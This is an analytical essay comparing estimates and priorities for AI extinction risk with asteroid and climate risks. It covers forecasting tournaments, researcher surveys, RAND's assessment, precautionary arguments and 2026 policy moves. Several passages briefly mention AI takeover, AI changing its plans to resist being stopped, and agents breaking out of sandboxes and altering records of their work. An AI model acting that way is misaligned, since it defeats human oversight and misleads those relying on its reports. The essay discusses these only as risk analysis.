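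Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative type, this process needn't end in a collapse. The economy could keep growing while people lost their influence over it. In a response published in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a co-author of the work says extinction could follow too, either quickly after an AI goes out of control or more gradually. The slow version would require AI-run businesses and governments to use so much land and energy that people could no longer support themselves.

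Countries that earn most of their money from oil provide some evidence about the first part of this argument. Many of their governments need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. But Norway has remained a democracy despite enormous oil revenues, so strong institutions can protect people's influence even when the state has another source of income. People might also keep their votes and their ownership of the companies that use AI. Those protections would have to last indefinitely, though, and would depend on courts, police and armies that might rely heavily on AI.

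### How far the comparisons hold

The decisive type of AI catastrophe resembles a large asteroid impact. Both would be sudden and could affect the whole world, and the damage couldn't be repaired if nobody survived. The best protection against either is to prevent it.

But a capable AI might change its plans when people tried to stop it, while an asteroid won't change course to avoid a spacecraft sent to deflect it. An AI might also continue to act against any survivors. An asteroid impact would be over within moments, leaving survivors free to look for food and rebuild.

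Some differences between AI and asteroids are more reassuring. People can decide not to build a dangerous AI, whereas an asteroid already exists. To kill everyone, an AI would have to be connected to physical systems, and RAND's scenarios all involve long preparations that people could detect. Even a decisive AI catastrophe might therefore begin slowly. It could also follow years of gradual harm, since a takeover would be easier if people had already handed control of the power grid and the army to AI.

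Accumulative AI risk is more like climate change. Many people contribute to the harm while doing things that benefit them, and no single decision causes it. The damage can spread from one system to another, as when a bad harvest leads to unrest, and society may cross thresholds that nobody recognises until afterwards. In both cases, waiting for a dramatic event would mean acting too late.

The main difference is what people can measure. Scientists know how much CO<sub>2</sub> is in the air and can calculate roughly how much warming it will cause. No similar measurement exists for trust in institutions or people's influence over their governments, and researchers would struggle to say how much of any decline was due to AI. Setting a target for disempowerment is also much harder for a government than setting one for emissions.

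Accumulative AI harm should in one respect be easier to reverse than damage from climate change. CO<sub>2</sub> stays in the air for thousands of years whatever voters decide, whereas a country can repeal a bad law, rebuild a trusted news service or take a task back from an AI system. This would not hold if AI had weakened the elections, courts and public debate that people would need to reverse the harm.

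## Estimates of AI, asteroid and climate risk set side by side

An AI catastrophe could unfold like an asteroid impact or climate change and still be far more or far less likely than either. Two sources estimate the likelihood of several hazards, which makes them easier to compare. Ord's *The Precipice* estimates the chance that each hazard will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. The other source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions, and experts on the various risks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

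| | Ord, 2020 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction |
| Period | Next hundred years | By 2100 | By 2100 |
| AI | 10% (1 in 10) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% (1 in 30) | – | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | – | – |
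| Asteroids and comets | 0.0001% (1 in 1,000,000) | – | – |
| All causes | 17% (1 in 6) | 6% | 1% |

Each tournament figure is a group's median, or middle, answer. The tournament mainly asked about nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, and it grouped asteroids with other natural hazards, so it has no figures comparable to Ord's for climate change and asteroids. It counted a world population of under 5,000 as extinction, whereas Ord's estimates also cover unrecoverable collapse and permanent tyranny. People often omit these distinctions when they repeat the numbers. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents Ord's 1 in 6 as the probability of human extinction by 2100.

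Ord's figures and the tournament's both predate AI systems like those of 2026. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Ord considers AI 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to end humanity's prospects, and 100 times as likely as nuclear war. In the tournament, both experts and superforecasters put the risk from AI at only about five times that from nuclear war, even though the experts' figure for AI is eight times the superforecasters'. The order of the other hazards also varies. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times that from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at seven times that from engineered pathogens.

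### How people arrive at the numbers

The asteroid estimate starts from counts of past impacts and of the asteroids that astronomers have already tracked. Estimators need judgement only near the end, to decide what share of the remaining possible impacts would cause human extinction.

Climate risk estimates rely on models where asteroid estimates rely on counts, and the models cover fewer of the steps leading to catastrophe. They give a probability for each amount of warming, such as a less than 1 per cent chance of passing 4°C this century. If Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate came entirely from warming above 4°C, at least one in ten cases of such warming would have to end in existential catastrophe. No climate model produces that figure, so it has to come from someone's opinion about farming, war and how people would cope.

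Estimates of AI risk rest almost entirely on judgement, because nobody can count past AI catastrophes and no agreed model converts a system's abilities into a number of deaths. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton recently called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

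Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that "p(doom)", the AI industry's shorthand for the probability of doom, sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right that such a figure doesn't deserve the authority of a measured frequency. But a number can still be a useful way to state a belief, since "10 per cent" is easier to disagree with than "a serious possibility". It becomes misleading when readers compare it with an asteroid rate as though the two came from similar work.

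Repetition can also make a figure look better supported than it is. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. He warns that the answers aren't independent judgements, because the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. People who answer surveys have often read those polls too.

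### Newer estimates of AI risk

The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish on AI. In 2023 it asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median estimate of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Grey and Segerie report a mean of 14.4 per cent for a version of the question limited to the next hundred years.

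AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, from 1,489 answers.

The median may have doubled because of only a modest shift in opinion, since people tend to answer in round numbers and 5 and 10 per cent are neighbouring choices. The mean rose by less than two percentage points. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 took part, and nobody knows whether the others were less worried or didn't have time.

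Other recent figures vary in who gave them, for what period and about which outcome:

| Who | When | Period | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | None given | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | None given | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 10% |
| 59 people at a meeting on existential security | February 2026 | Before 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Median 25% |
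| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | March 2026 | By 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Next decade | Extinction | Above 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | None given | Extinction | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Three years | Extinction | 70% |

The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)*, and the last two come from Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He describes Williams's estimate as second-hand and conditional on no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it isn't a forecast of what will happen.

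Hubinger's estimate has been repeated with a shorter time period than he gave. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary above the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says "this decade", although the article itself gives the right period. Shendruk quotes him correctly but then restates his claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. The same probability over four years instead of ten is a much stronger claim.

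These estimates differ greatly on the total risk but less on AI's share of it, which is large in all of them. Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from all causes at 5 per cent and attribute about three-fifths of that to AI, the same share as in Ord's estimates. In the tournament, AI's share was about half for experts and two-fifths for superforecasters, though medians from separate questions need not sum to the total.

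Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That policy preference can't be used as an estimate of extinction risk, because someone could hold it whether they put the risk at 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

### How far the estimates disagree

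The researchers' answers vary widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of those in the December 2024 survey gave 1 per cent or less and another quarter gave 25 per cent or more, with some giving 100. He concludes that a non-expert can't defer to a field whose members disagree.

The tournament's superforecasters disagreed even more. Among 88 of them, the highest estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war clustered more closely, around 1 in 1,000, although one superforecaster answered 1 in a trillion.

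When estimates differ this much, the choice between median and mean can matter more than the evidence. If nine forecasters put a risk at one in a million and the tenth puts it at 10 per cent, the median is one in a million, but the mean is about 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times higher.

Asteroid estimates also differ, but the reasons are easy to find. Salotti's work implies about a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century, 300 times lower than Ord's figure. Much of the gap exists because Salotti counts only bodies around 100 kilometres across, whereas Ord includes smaller ones. Better modelling of the winter after an impact could narrow the gap. So few researchers have published a probability of extinction from climate change that there is little spread to measure. Researchers argue mainly about whether anyone has studied the worst cases properly.

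Some sceptics would reverse Ord's order. Yann LeCun has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction, which on Ord's figures means a risk below 1 in 1,000,000. When pressed for a number in 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent, or 1 in 5 million.

Thorstad argues that leading writers on existential risk set their estimates much higher than the evidence allows. If he is right to doubt that AI will keep getting proportionately better at designing AI, anyone whose high estimate relies on such gains should lower it. He also thinks the scientific literature doesn't support Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Both demands for evidence seem fair. But his own figure of 1 in 5 million needs support too, because even a small chance of a serious mistake in his reasoning could outweigh a number that low.

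#### Why discussion didn't settle it

The tournament gave participants four months to exchange arguments and paid for persuasive ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought as a wrong forecast became less likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

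People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Each estimate may therefore partly reflect a general outlook on catastrophe. The pattern could also have a sound basis, because someone who expects very capable AI might reasonably expect it to make weapons more dangerous.

Forecasters' track records haven't shown who judges long-term risk better. A follow-up found that experts' accuracy on near-term questions had no meaningful relationship to their estimates of long-term risk. Worried and unworried forecasters had made much the same short-term predictions. Members of the public who did well on near-term questions tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but this is weak evidence of who is right about the risk through 2100.

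Who took part also affected the results. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The movement aims to do the most good with the resources available and has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People who already feared AI may have been more willing to spend months forecasting human extinction.

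Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Learning those ideas might raise a researcher's estimate of the risk because the arguments are good, or researchers who already worry might be the ones who read about them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

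### How wording changes the answer

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates and found that the format of a question can strongly affect the estimates people give. Respondents who answered in percentages gave median estimates of 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample gave their answers as "a 1-in-X chance" after seeing examples of likely and unlikely events. These included a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president.

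The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and to 1 in 30 million for AI extinction, each a drop by a factor of more than half a million. Taken literally, respondents first thought AI extinction was more likely than most accidents, and then thought it was a third as likely as a given baby becoming US president.

The follow-up introduced the odds and the examples together, so it doesn't show which did more to lower the answers. A percentage scale may push people towards whole numbers, making 1 per cent feel like the lowest acceptable answer. A list that includes one-in-10-million events may push them towards lower estimates. Neither format shows what people really think, and most respondents probably had no particular number in mind before being asked.

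An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, because many experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still matter. The experts' estimate of 3 per cent would become about 1 in 33,000 if the other format lowered it by a factor of only 1,000.

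Smaller changes in format also affect answers. In an experiment on health-related questions, people who marked their answer on a visual scale gave fewer responses of exactly 0, 50 or 100 per cent than people who could write any number. AI Impacts let researchers write any number, so a few of the most extreme answers it received may be rough ways of saying "no" or "certainly". Between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on which version of the 2023 question they saw, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad.

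Even the ranking of the hazards can change with the question and the audience. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70 per cent of respondents thought nuclear war was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. AI ranked seventh of nine threats, below asteroids, at 44 per cent. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees gave a median probability of about 50 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between attendees and AI researchers largely to who chose to attend, along with changes to the question's wording and the progress of AI since 2023.

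### Why a yearly average misleads

Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI and one in a million for asteroids both cover a century. Dividing the asteroid estimate by a hundred gives about 1 in 100 million a year, which is a sensible figure for almost any year. Doing the same for AI would be misleading if the risk comes mainly from the transition to advanced AI, because it would then be concentrated in the years around that transition.

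A 10 per cent risk over a century averages about 0.1 per cent a year. If all the danger falls in a single decade, say the 2040s, the risk is about 1 per cent in each of those ten years and zero in the other ninety. The average then understates the annual risk tenfold during that decade and overstates it for the rest of the century.

The tournament forecasts put much less of the risk before the end of 2030 than an even spread would. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, that would give about 0.04 per cent by the end of 2030, but their median for 2030 was 0.0001 per cent, roughly 400 times lower. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02 per cent, about a fifteenth of what an even spread of their own 2100 forecast would give.

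Which hazard ranks first can depend on the period considered. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100.

Hubinger's estimate of at least 10 per cent in a decade would add up to at least 65 per cent over a century if the rate were steady, far more than Ord's 10 per cent. But if he expects the dangerous change within ten years and little risk afterwards, his total could be close to Ord's, and the two would disagree mainly about when the change will happen.

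### RAND's comparison without probabilities

In its 2024 assessment for the US government, RAND estimated the likelihood of each of six hazards where it could, but deliberately didn't base its comparison on those estimates.

Willis and colleagues at RAND say the evidence on many of these hazards is too sparse to estimate probabilities with confidence, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Formal methods of collecting expert opinion can sometimes fill such gaps, but they think these methods would probably fall short for very new or poorly understood risks. They expect to have low confidence in probabilities for such risks "from any source for the foreseeable future", which in effect includes most of the AI figures above.

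The other reason is that the hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". RAND instead asked how each hazard unfolds, what it could do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is.

| Hazard | What RAND reports about likelihood | How it rates the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |
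| Asteroids and comets | Average intervals between impacts of each size | A geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, limited knowledge of their timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of more than 4°C | Robust near-term temperature predictions, significant uncertainty about tipping points |
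| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| Severe pandemics | Human behaviour makes them likelier | Strong for natural pandemics, little for accidents and attacks |

Of the six hazards, AI has the weakest evidence. For each of the others, RAND could point to past events, measurements or a well-understood part of the mechanism, but for AI it found little evidence about either the likelihood or the consequences. RAND's summary mentions human extinction under asteroids and nuclear war, while the worst outcomes it lists for AI are disempowerment, the destabilisation of society, and the worsening of other catastrophic risks.

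Good evidence about how often a disaster happens doesn't establish whether it could kill everyone. RAND's figure for supereruptions implies a chance of about 1 in 150 per century, far higher than for any asteroid impact with worldwide effects. But people survived the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause extinction. Comparing frequencies alone would therefore probably greatly overstate the extinction risk from supervolcanoes.

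RAND's approach helps to show the limits of understanding and where people could intervene. More observation can produce a usable probability for asteroids, but RAND thinks the true probability of nuclear war can't be known, however long experts study it. The drawback is that a government dividing a budget between hazards still needs some view of how likely they are. If analysts don't state one, officials may rely on guesses that nobody has examined.

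The assessment projects that over the next decade the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes will stay the same or fall and the risk from the other hazards will rise, though the size of the increase for AI is uncertain. Its rating of the AI evidence predates the break-ins of 2026, but those show little about the later steps towards a catastrophe.

Willis and colleagues warn against reading low confidence as low probability. They use "low confidence" to mean that present understanding could easily change, and they apply it to most of the steps by which any of the six hazards might lead to the collapse of civilisation or extinction. New evidence could therefore greatly change a careful estimate of AI risk in either direction, while one more asteroid survey would probably change Ord's estimate of one in a million only slightly.

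## Whether AI extinction risk deserves the same priority

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement mentions neither asteroids nor climate change, but the risks it names are only examples, introduced by "such as", so the omission doesn't imply that other hazards matter less. The climate scientist Alan Robock and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben both signed it, and neither is likely to think climate change is unimportant.

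The statement also gives no probabilities, and it links only AI to extinction. Pandemics and nuclear war would be priorities even if they could never kill everyone, because they could kill many millions of people. A reader can therefore accept it without believing that AI is as likely as nuclear war to cause a disaster, or that disease could cause human extinction.

Two risks can deserve the same priority even if one is more likely, because priority also depends on how much people can reduce each one. As an invented example, suppose nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity this century and AI has a 1 in 100 chance. A treaty would halve the nuclear risk, while a research programme that costs the same would remove only a hundredth of the AI risk. The treaty would reduce the total risk by about 1 in 2,000 and the research by 1 in 10,000, so the treaty would be the better use of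 the money even though AI is ten times as dangerous.

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, asked for more than the statement did. He recalled how countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and called for "the same level of effort" on AI. This request is harder to defend than the statement because it depends on what the effort would achieve. Hendrycks also wanted people to deal with harms that AI was already causing.

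Many people agree with the sentence when polled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. But respondents could agree without giving anything up, or saying what they would give up.

### How small a risk must be before people can ignore it

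The philosopher Huw Price defends taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously without claiming that it is likely. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

Hospitals and courts already apply versions of this rule. Emergency rooms examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so serious. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one, so those who want to dismiss it should carry most of the burden of proof.

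His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated it at about 1 in 100.

At the managers' figure, the expected number of deaths per launch was 7 ÷ 100,000, or 0.00007. A hazard that could kill all 8 billion people would need a probability of about 1 in 110 trillion to have the same expected number of deaths. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe. Price suggests a looser limit of about 1 in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. For a disaster that killed everyone, this limit would still mean 800 expected deaths, and Price calls it only a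 crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

By this standard, even some sceptics' estimates are too high to ignore. Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million for a catastrophe by 2070 is twice Price's limit. However, it isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight is for AI. If a flight corresponds to the release of one AI model, and companies release 100 a year, the limit would allow a total risk of about 0.1 per cent over a century. If a flight corresponds to the whole century, the limit would be 10,000 times stricter.

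A more basic objection is that this reasoning could make any imaginable disaster urgent. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for the victim's wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify handing over the wallet. Richards and colleagues compare worry about AI with Pascal's original wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else at any probability above zero.

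Extinction is only finitely bad in this sense, but the numbers can become large enough to cause the same problem. With Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>16</sup> possible future lives, a 1 in 10 billion chance of extinction would mean losing a million lives on average. Anyone can invent a scenario with odds like that, including one in which *abandoning* AI causes extinction because only AI could have stopped some later disaster. Without evidence, there would be no reason to act on either.

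The best reply is that the size of a possible disaster counts only if someone has given good reason to think its probability isn't negligible. Price accepts that this objection is reasonable and would rely on experts to judge whether a hazard meets the condition. He thinks AI meets it easily, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny".

Those probabilities are weaker support than he suggests. Changing the question's format in the survey of college graduates pushed the median answer below Price's limit, and a stated probability isn't evidence of a danger unless the person has good reasons for it. AI has a stronger case for passing the test because people can describe how a catastrophe might happen and have already seen some of the early steps, such as agents breaking out of a sandbox and altering records of their work. That is enough to distinguish AI from the mugger's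 promise, though it doesn't make extinction likely.

Passing the test doesn't settle how much priority AI should get. Price's rule supports continuing to watch a danger and taking precautions with few downsides, for asteroids as well as AI. It gives less support to measures with large downsides, such as a long ban on advanced AI, which could delay useful medicines and other benefits. The greater a precaution's downsides, the more it matters whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

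### Dangers that are already here

On the day the statement appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They pointed out that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun, while extinction from AI was still conjecture.

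The critics also argued that the company leaders who signed should close their data centres if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. If the leaders thought such systems were still far off, the critics considered inequality and the use of AI by power-hungry governments more pressing. They added that a person using AI could cause almost any of the feared harms long before an AI could do so alone.

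Present harms have a strong claim on attention, especially when people know how to reduce them. But a danger can be urgent before it hurts anyone, because urgency depends on how soon the chance to prevent it will pass. An asteroid due to strike in 20 years harms nobody now, but it is much easier to deflect early than late. For AI, the time left to act depends on how quickly systems improve and how long safeguards take to develop, and nobody knows either well.

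People are already dying in heatwaves and wars, but the chance that warming or nuclear war will kill *everyone* is an extrapolation, as is the chance that AI will. A fair comparison would set present climate deaths beside AI's present harms, and extinction risk from climate change beside extinction risk from AI. Climate change does far more harm today, but it is much less clear which poses the greater extinction risk, and many forecasters would put AI first.

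A company leader who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent might still keep the company open, believing that research and testing would lower the risk and that closing would leave the work to less careful rivals. That argument is very convenient for someone who runs an AI company, so outsiders have good reason to want independent checks.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) likewise favoured dealing with more urgent harms first, partly on the ground that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research "even at the level of a normal human technician". But according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament on 30 November 2026 that AI building better AI without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The argument for putting other harms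 first is weaker now that such systems can no longer safely be assumed to be decades away.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Richards and colleagues instead object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as mass surveillance, biased decisions and job losses. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. They think some research on extinction is worthwhile, but that it shouldn't get the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. In their view, making extinction a priority could weaken efforts against known harms, but working on those harms wouldn't hinder efforts to prevent extinction.

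They compare AI with asteroids, on which the world spends relatively little because it has chosen to concentrate on problems such as clean energy. But low spending doesn't have to mean low priority. Astronomers have already found most of the large near-Earth asteroids, and surveying the sky costs far less than replacing the world's power stations. The example is better evidence that a modest budget can achieve a lot when people know how to spend it.

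The distraction claim is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several possible effects of AI.

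The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones.

One exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the many comparisons, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third experiment, so it may well have been due to chance.

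These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or unemployment, but much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers highly, whereas a minister who gives money or parliamentary time to one has less for the other. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

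Reducing extinction risk and reducing AI's present harms conflict more under some measures than others. Better monitoring of AI agents could prevent break-ins now and might help against a more dangerous system later. Limits on publishing model weights could keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but Richards and colleagues warn that such limits might also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. If they did, a regulator would have to choose between the two aims.

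Warning about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a reason to doubt the campaigns' tactics, but it doesn't bear on the size of the risk.

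### What people can do about each hazard

The case for giving a hazard priority is stronger when people know how to reduce it, and they know less about how to reduce the risk from AI than the risks from asteroids or climate change.

| Hazard | Main way to reduce the risk | What experience shows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Find the object early and deflect it | Surveys work, and the DART mission moved a small asteroid | Possibly one space agency |
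| Climate change | Cut greenhouse gas emissions | Each cut reduces warming, but progress is too slow | All large emitters |
| AI | Add safeguards, or limit what developers build | Safeguards stop some misbehaviour in current systems | Every developer of the most capable systems |

One country could deflect an asteroid on behalf of everyone. No country can stop climate change alone, but every tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> it avoids emitting helps, whatever other countries do. The risk from AI may depend most on the least careful developer. If nine companies control their systems well but a tenth builds one that escapes control, the precautions of the other nine might not prevent a disaster, although their systems and expertise could help contain it.

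Safeguards include testing a model before release, monitoring what it does, protecting its weights from theft and training it to behave as its developers intend. These let people keep using AI, but nobody has shown that they would work on a system far more capable than its operators. Limiting how capable a system developers may build wouldn't require solving that problem, but to enforce the limit, governments would have to agree on what to measure and be able to detect cheating. Training the largest models currently takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but better methods could reduce the hardware needed.

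Spending on the hazards also differs greatly. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes cutting emissions as by far the largest effort against any human-made catastrophic risk. It cites a 2007 estimate by Matheny that halving this century's chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact would be worth much more than it cost. It also cites spending of about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, when companies were spending billions on making AI more capable.

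Budgets have grown since then but are still small. WSOC-TV reports that the US government's AI institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. That puts the British budget at about $80 million, a thousandth of the $81 billion Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

Low spending on AI safety suggests that cheap and useful work may remain, but it doesn't show that the field should receive as much money as clean energy, because nobody can say how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk. Climate scientists can at least estimate how much warming a given cut in emissions prevents.

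### Where governments and companies stand

Governments disagree about how much priority to give the extinction risk from AI. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he had no concerns about it, and that EU officials, US lawmakers and staff at AI companies called for limits the same week. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails.

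Britain has come closest to treating AI as the 2023 statement recommends. Burnham plans to make control of AI the main goal of the country's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open with governments and the public, independent experts to provide oversight, and the technology to stay out of the hands of "bad actors". He hopes G20 members will sign a proposed "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. When an interviewer asked his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about human extinction, Narayan said he was "incredibly worried", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

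On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. He still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he expects it to bring great benefits.

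Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei also wants laws requiring risk assessments before training, independent testing, and outside evaluators inside AI companies. He would limit the use of AI to build more capable AI and let regulators block training or deployment when the risk is unacceptable. Unlike a voluntary delay, such laws would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But Lazar and colleagues warned in 2023 that rules proposed by industry leaders could strengthen those leaders' power, so it matters who writes and runs the tests.

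US Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced AI work until safety rules exist. International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that in January he plans to reintroduce the bill. He admits that critics might be right that AI will develop safely, but would rather take precautions, an approach similar to Price's rule. Price's argument supports some precaution, but doesn't show that a ban is the right one.

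According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November's elections. Even if every Democrat backed a strong AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 normally required in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin favours strong rules but thinks narrower measures have a better chance, such as making companies fix the security weaknesses that could let foreign governments steal their model weights.
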